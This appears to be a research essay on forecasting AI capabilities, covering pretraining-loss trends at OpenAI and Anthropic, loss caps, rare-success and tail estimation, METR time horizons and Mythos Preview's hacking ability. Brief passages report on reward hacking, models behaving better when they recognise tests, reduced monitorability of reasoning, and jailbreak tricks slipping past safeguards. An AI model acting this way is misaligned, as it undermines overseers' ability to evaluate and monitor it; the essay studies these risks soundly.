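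The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code, which makes them better at predicting code even if they are no better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. This is some evidence against Ord's objection, but the models were not OpenAI's, and OpenAI may have changed its data mix more than other developers did.

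OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. This matters less for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all their losses in the same direction. It would be a bigger problem if the snapshot contained code written by OpenAI's models, because their successors might predict it especially well.

These artifacts could inflate the bend, but they probably don't explain all of it.

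### Possible causes

OpenAI may have been recovering from a stall. gw, who calls this the null hypothesis, notes that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research producing results at once. The record fits this account fairly well, since by Mowshowitz's reading GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had released several versions earlier.

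The pace OpenAI should have recovered to is less clear. If loss had kept falling at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, it would have been about 0.84 in November 2026. At the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it would have been about 0.62. The actual figure, 0.761, is between the two, so a return to normal progress could explain all of the fall or less than half of it, depending on which pace is taken as normal.

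Anthropic's record is a useful comparison because a stall at OpenAI should not affect it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists the figures. They come from a different test set, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
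| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It fell another 0.013 in about half a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year, which is a modest acceleration at most. The rate is 0.043 if we use the best internal model instead of Fable 5.2, but METR left out such a model in its fit for OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's flat years may explain part of the difference. This favors a stall at OpenAI as at least part of the explanation.

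More compute is another possible explanation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would test the idea directly. At Anthropic, compute seems to matter less than methods. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability.

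Better methods could have produced a fall in loss as large as OpenAI's without any extra compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. If the loss floor is 0.6, a slightly smaller efficiency gain would be enough to produce OpenAI's whole advance from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

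Some of those methods may have come from AI. Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but that an avalanche of such advances might come in 2027 or later. The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this evidence to mean that AI labor has roughly doubled the speed of research there. In the underlying report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

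A twofold speedup in research would not by itself make loss fall seven times as fast. Anthropic has the best evidence of AI-assisted research, but its curve bends less than OpenAI's, which also fits this explanation poorly. Recovery from a stall, together with better methods, currently seems the most likely explanation for OpenAI's curve, and AI could have supplied some of the methods.

OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing more data:

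| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Measurement artifact | The bend disappears when loss is per character, or on text other than code |
| Recovery after a stall | Small test models improved steadily from 2023 to 2026, and loss slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
| More compute | The bend disappears when loss is plotted against training compute |
| Better data or algorithms | The 2026 recipe beats older ones at equal compute |
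| AI-assisted research | Improvements arrive ever faster, and research logs trace them to AI |

The explanations also lead to different expectations for 2027. Progress should slow once a backlog runs out, whereas AI assistance should keep growing as the models improve. OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November, 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate, so there was no sign yet of a slowdown.

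### Equal loss, different capability

Capability has followed a different path from loss. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. In April 2026 it compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later releases from earlier ones. Across the index and two other metrics, a pair of lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

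In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar index from METR showed a matching change in trend.

Individual models show the same separation. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
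| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that capability depends on more than loss, whatever scale one uses for capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Models with lower loss still tend to score higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. Anthropic's lowest loss and highest score (186.3) belong to the same internal model. The relationship is loose, though, even among recent models. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

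On 5 December, according to Techkoll, METR researchers proposed an explanation for the missing break. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. This skill raises benchmark scores but doesn't lower pretraining loss. On this account, OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from better use of output tokens, and its 2026 progress came more from better base models. Overall capability could then rise steadily while the sources of progress changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis. It would be more convincing if someone measured the two contributions separately, for example by limiting each model to the same number of output tokens.

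Anthropic's recent acceleration on the index is also disputed. The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, points out that each company sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI-assisted research, because coding agents were not yet good enough, so reinforcement learning may explain Anthropic's as well. This seems a reasonable objection to treating the index as evidence that AI is speeding up research. It doesn't explain the bend in OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning doesn't change that loss.

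### Separating loss from time

Since loss tends to fall and capability tends to rise over time, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Ivanov tried to separate them with a regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The fitted formula has the form

score = a − b·(loss of the base model) + c·(release date in years)

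where a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the yearly gain in capability among models whose base models have the same loss. Ivanov found c = 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so capability at fixed loss rose about half as fast as the frontier. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data.

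If the result transfers to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into post-training, which could make capability at fixed loss rise faster than 6.9 points a year. But makers of open-weight models can train them on the output of stronger closed models, so some of the gain at fixed loss may come from other companies' better base models. If so, a cap that covered everyone would remove that source of gains and could slow progress by more than half.

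The sample is also small, and models from one company often share a base model and a training method. Restricting the analysis to a single company changed the estimate more than Ivanov's other checks did, although 52% was still within the margin of error. The estimate is good evidence that post-training matters a lot, but the exact share is uncertain.

### Loss as a limit

Pachocki's list pairs losses with capabilities after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". He is right about the list. Someone who knew in 2023 that a model would reach a loss of 0.76 would not have known that it would solve open problems in mathematics, and nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.70 will do.

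Researchers can already predict scores on known tasks, provided that the training recipe is fixed and small models already get some answers right. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. With an exponent of −0.3, for example, a model at 20% accuracy would reach 45% with ten times the compute and 67% with a hundred times. This method offers little help in predicting a capability that no existing model has.

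A stronger reply is that limits don't require such predictions. Developers could place them close together and test their models thoroughly at each one, so they would need to assume only that little changes between one limit and the next. Loss suits this because developers can measure it before post-training, and because it keeps falling after models reach the top score on a benchmark.

That assumption is still substantial. In controlled studies, some test scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value. It is also hard to tell how much effective compute separates two loss limits, because the floor is unknown. With an exponent of −1/6 again, going from OpenAI's current 0.732 to 0.70 would take 2.4 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, but 19 times if it is 0.65. Pachocki acknowledges that close to the floor, a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in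 capability. Equal steps in loss would then become increasingly dangerous as models improved, and nobody knows how quickly to shorten them.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's code would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

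Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the final product. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite however capable it is. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose little by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to make a worse product or cheat on the tests.

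Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on loss would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which might be less safe. A flawed reward can teach a model to seek reward instead of doing what its users want. Anthropic ran an automated audit on four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. As Kaplan admits, this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved better for that reason.

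OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover much of what loss leaves out. But developers can run those tests only on a model that has finished training, so they could not use them to decide beforehand whether training it was safe.

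## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from smaller models, small samples and trends

Testing a finished model can show that it is dangerous, but may leave too little time for companies to prepare safeguards, which can take months, and for software makers to fix flaws. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier warnings by counting very rare successes in small models, fine-tuning small models on the task, extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test, or extending trends over time. Hacking is a good test case because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, and because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend in 2026.

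### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 tries will almost always score zero on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such rates by letting a model try a problem until it had succeeded r times, with r as low as 1 or 2, or had made about 100,000 attempts. If the model reaches r successes on attempt K, its estimated success rate is r/K.

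To extrapolate, they used the formula behind the mirage argument. For a model of size N, the success rate is

p = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are fitted constants. Then −ln p follows an ordinary power law. Here is an example with α = 0.3:

| Relative model size | −ln p | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 23% |

With 100 attempts, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would score zero 73% of the time. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly in the third model.

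Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted the formula either to the average success rate or to each problem separately, using the loss to help with problems that the small models never solved.

| Task | Actual | Forecast from the average | Forecast by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
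| Programming, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the best of these eight forecasts. The other seven were off by about 2% to 21%, which is still accurate for such low rates. But the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, so the extrapolation was short.

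Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upward. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimates average about nine times the true rate, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Stopping at the second success reduces the bias to a factor of about two. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K, where r is the number of successes and K is the number of samples, then removes the remaining bias.

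A more serious problem is that some abilities improve faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, improvement sped up as models got larger. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Chains of reasoning steps cannot explain the speedup, because Hu and colleagues prove that such chains slow the improvement as the hardest step comes to dominate. They suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the network grows.

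Suppose a model of size N can do a task in two ways, one with a success rate p given by −ln p = 9·N^(−0.1) and the other by −ln p = 20·N^(−0.5), and the model's overall success rate is that of the better way. Up to about N = 7, the first way is better, so every measurement reflects it. Extrapolating from those measurements to N = 100 gives a success rate of 0.34%, but the second way will succeed 13.5% of the time at that size. More attempts with the small models would not have revealed this.

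The method also needs tasks that can't be solved by guessing, which rules out multiple choice. Many hacking tests qualify because the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a protected system. However, an AI agent may need hours for one attempt at a realistic attack, so 100,000 attempts per problem would usually cost too much.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a model further on examples of a task makes its score start to rise at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore in a weaker model. They used this to forecast when larger models would manage the task from a prompt alone:

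1. Take several small models, or checkpoints from one training run, that score no better than chance.
2. Fine-tune each on different amounts of task data, D.
3. Fit the scores with A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise.
4. Let E depend on the data as E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C, and extrapolate down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

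They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions and a test of grammatical judgment. They fitted it to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then used models with 7 and 13 billion to check where the rise actually began. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then left out the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. They could forecast the rise up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times on the other two.

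An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. If the loss floor is 1.5 and excess loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, reducing loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 3.8 times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success while misjudging the required compute by a factor nearly as large as the method's forecasting range.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder coding benchmark, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that performance would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2.

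It is unclear why fine-tuning has this effect. It may draw out a skill the model already has, or speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused. If it only draws out existing skills, the method will miss any that first form in larger models. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents on tasks like hacking, which combine many skills. But a fine-tuned small model is useful evidence even without the extrapolation, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune it too.

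### Estimating rare outputs from the tail

A dangerous output can also be rare because few users ask for it in a way that works. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how a single model will behave when it handles far more queries than its developer tested.

Each query has some probability p of producing a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few largest. Engineers use extreme-value theory for a similar problem, estimating the worst flood in a hundred years from a shorter record. The theory shows that the upper tails of many kinds of data take one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the score −ln(−ln p) has the Gumbel form, in which the tail is exponential. For the riskiest query among n, −ln p is then roughly a power law in n. They fit this power law to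 the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

In the next example, a developer estimates the first two rows from a test of 1,000 queries and extrapolates the rest:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

Even if no single query is very risky, the total risk can matter. A million queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, will produce about ten harmful answers.

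In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 automatically written requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 such queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), though 72% fell within a factor of ten. When the forecasts went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error here, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

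The researchers could check forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Companies handle billions of queries a day, at least a million times as many as in a test of a thousand. The method also assumes that the test and later use draw on the same kinds of queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including such a query. If it doesn't, the ten riskiest queries provide no evidence about the trick. A deployment with 100,000 queries will contain about two. Once attackers learn that the trick works, they will use it much more often, and the forecast will no longer apply.

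This method can estimate how often a model's safeguards will let a harmful hacking request through, but it cannot forecast how skilled the next model will be at hacking.

### METR's task-length trend

The best-known forecasts of AI capability extend a time trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and does not tell us how long the model works on them. METR, which maintains the measure, has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from a few seconds to 30 hours long. For each model it fits the curve

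p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By 2026 the same procedure gave a doubling time of about four months for recent models, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The horizon grows 3.3 times a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8 times a year if it doubles every four. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Extending the trends from there to the end of 2027 gives roughly 110 hours at the slower rate and 540 hours at the faster one.

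The shape of the trend is also uncertain. The same forum post fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data. All four fit the past data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's older data rule out some shapes. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so these data could not show when growth will level off.

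### Why the horizon might grow steadily

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple reason why success falls with task length. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate is 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the horizon then means halving the rate of fatal mistakes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' view that the gains come mainly from greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

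A single half-life would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth, probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over tasks with different half-lives gives a slower decline than any exponential, as in the earlier cases of mixed rates. This affects estimates of danger, because at 16 times the 50% horizon a single half-life gives a success rate of 0.0015%, while METR's curve with β = 1 gives 6%.

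Explaining the horizon's growth over time requires a reason for mistakes to become rarer at a steady pace, and growth in compute is an obvious candidate. If the horizon follows a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially over time, then the horizon also grows exponentially, just as loss falls exponentially under a power law. The horizon would then take longer to double if spending on compute grew more slowly. A change in training methods, such as more reinforcement learning, could also change the exponent.

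### How much depends on the statistical model

METR (2026) examined how its analytical choices affect the results. Treating Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the task length at which it crosses 50%.

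Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The human times are also noisy, since one in five attempts differs from METR's estimate of the true task length by more than a factor of about three. METR considers the small number and selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

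The growth rate of time horizons seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) propagated the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

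Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise the deeper objection that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so it rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted held-out results better than the type of curve METR uses on all 12 measures they tried.

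This does not make the exponential growth an artifact. Nguyen and Fithian accept it as an empirical finding, and their own estimate of general ability, plotted against time and rescaled, almost matched METR's plot. But there is no reason to expect the relation between task length and difficulty to stay the same for tasks that take weeks or months. If it flattens again, time horizons could jump without much gain in ability.

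In some fields, how long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of paid programming jobs, which roughly reflects the hours they take, and a model's success on them. METR also builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might be able to do in a year or two, which could make progress on its tests look steady.

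### Dated forecasts

In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

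The forecast will be hard to score because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. By November, progress was still rapid but increasingly hard to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers also used seven years of data, up to April 2026, to forecast models' time horizon on tasks they complete without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that it would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released the same year, probably already had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, so the trend failed within months.

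### Hacking ability in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous to release generally. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared the model's score with the index's linear trend since early 2025.

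On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The analysts built the index after both releases, so these figures measure how surprising the models were but don't test an advance forecast. The figures mostly reflect skill at exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

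The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the rise may come partly from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

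Small samples made part of Mythos Preview's jump in cyber capability look sharper. In one simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the other models may have had some ability to complete it. Measuring partial progress through an attack is more informative than counting completions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks and a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly.

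Whether this counts as a break in the trend depends on what one holds fixed. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, argues that the model was roughly as capable as one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. A trend over time contains no information about when a company will train a larger model. A scaling law for hacking scores within Anthropic's model family might have predicted more of the jump, if the training recipe had stayed the same.

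The seven-month lead mattered in practice even if the underlying progress was smooth. A software maker that relied on the trend would have expected this level of exploitation in about November and been unprepared for it in April.

### Testing intervals and thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each level of capability requires. As with limits on pretraining loss, a company that tests only at intervals has to assume that its models change little between tests. It also has to assume that they approach a threshold gradually enough for it to prepare the next safeguards.

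Early frameworks specified these intervals. OpenAI's draft of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not a guide to current commitments.

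Fine-tuning has predicted the start of a new ability at most about a fourfold increase in compute ahead. It could therefore give a company at best one interval's warning, and it gave less on two of the four tasks used to test it. Judged by loss alone, the interval looks cautious, because a fourfold increase in compute lowers excess loss by only about 21% if the exponent is −1/6.

A different weakness of intervals set in months is that they cover more progress when progress speeds up. Over six months, METR's time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every seven months and 2.8 if it doubles every four. METR also found signs of a general speedup in its assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

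Suppose a company wants new safeguards in place before a model reaches a horizon of 40 hours. It tests every six months, expects the horizon to double every four months, and allows for a twofold measurement error. It can then wait for the next test only if the current model's horizon is below about 7 hours. If it also allows for a model that arrives seven months ahead of trend, the limit falls to about 2 hours. Most of the safety margin therefore depends on how large a jump the company is willing to plan for, and the average growth rate is little help in choosing that size.

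If a model crosses a threshold between tests, the company will use it internally and guard its weights with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Testing before release can still protect the public, as it did when Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's abilities and restricted access. But the test has to use the final version. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version released in April was much stronger, so testing only the early checkpoint would have missed most of the jump.
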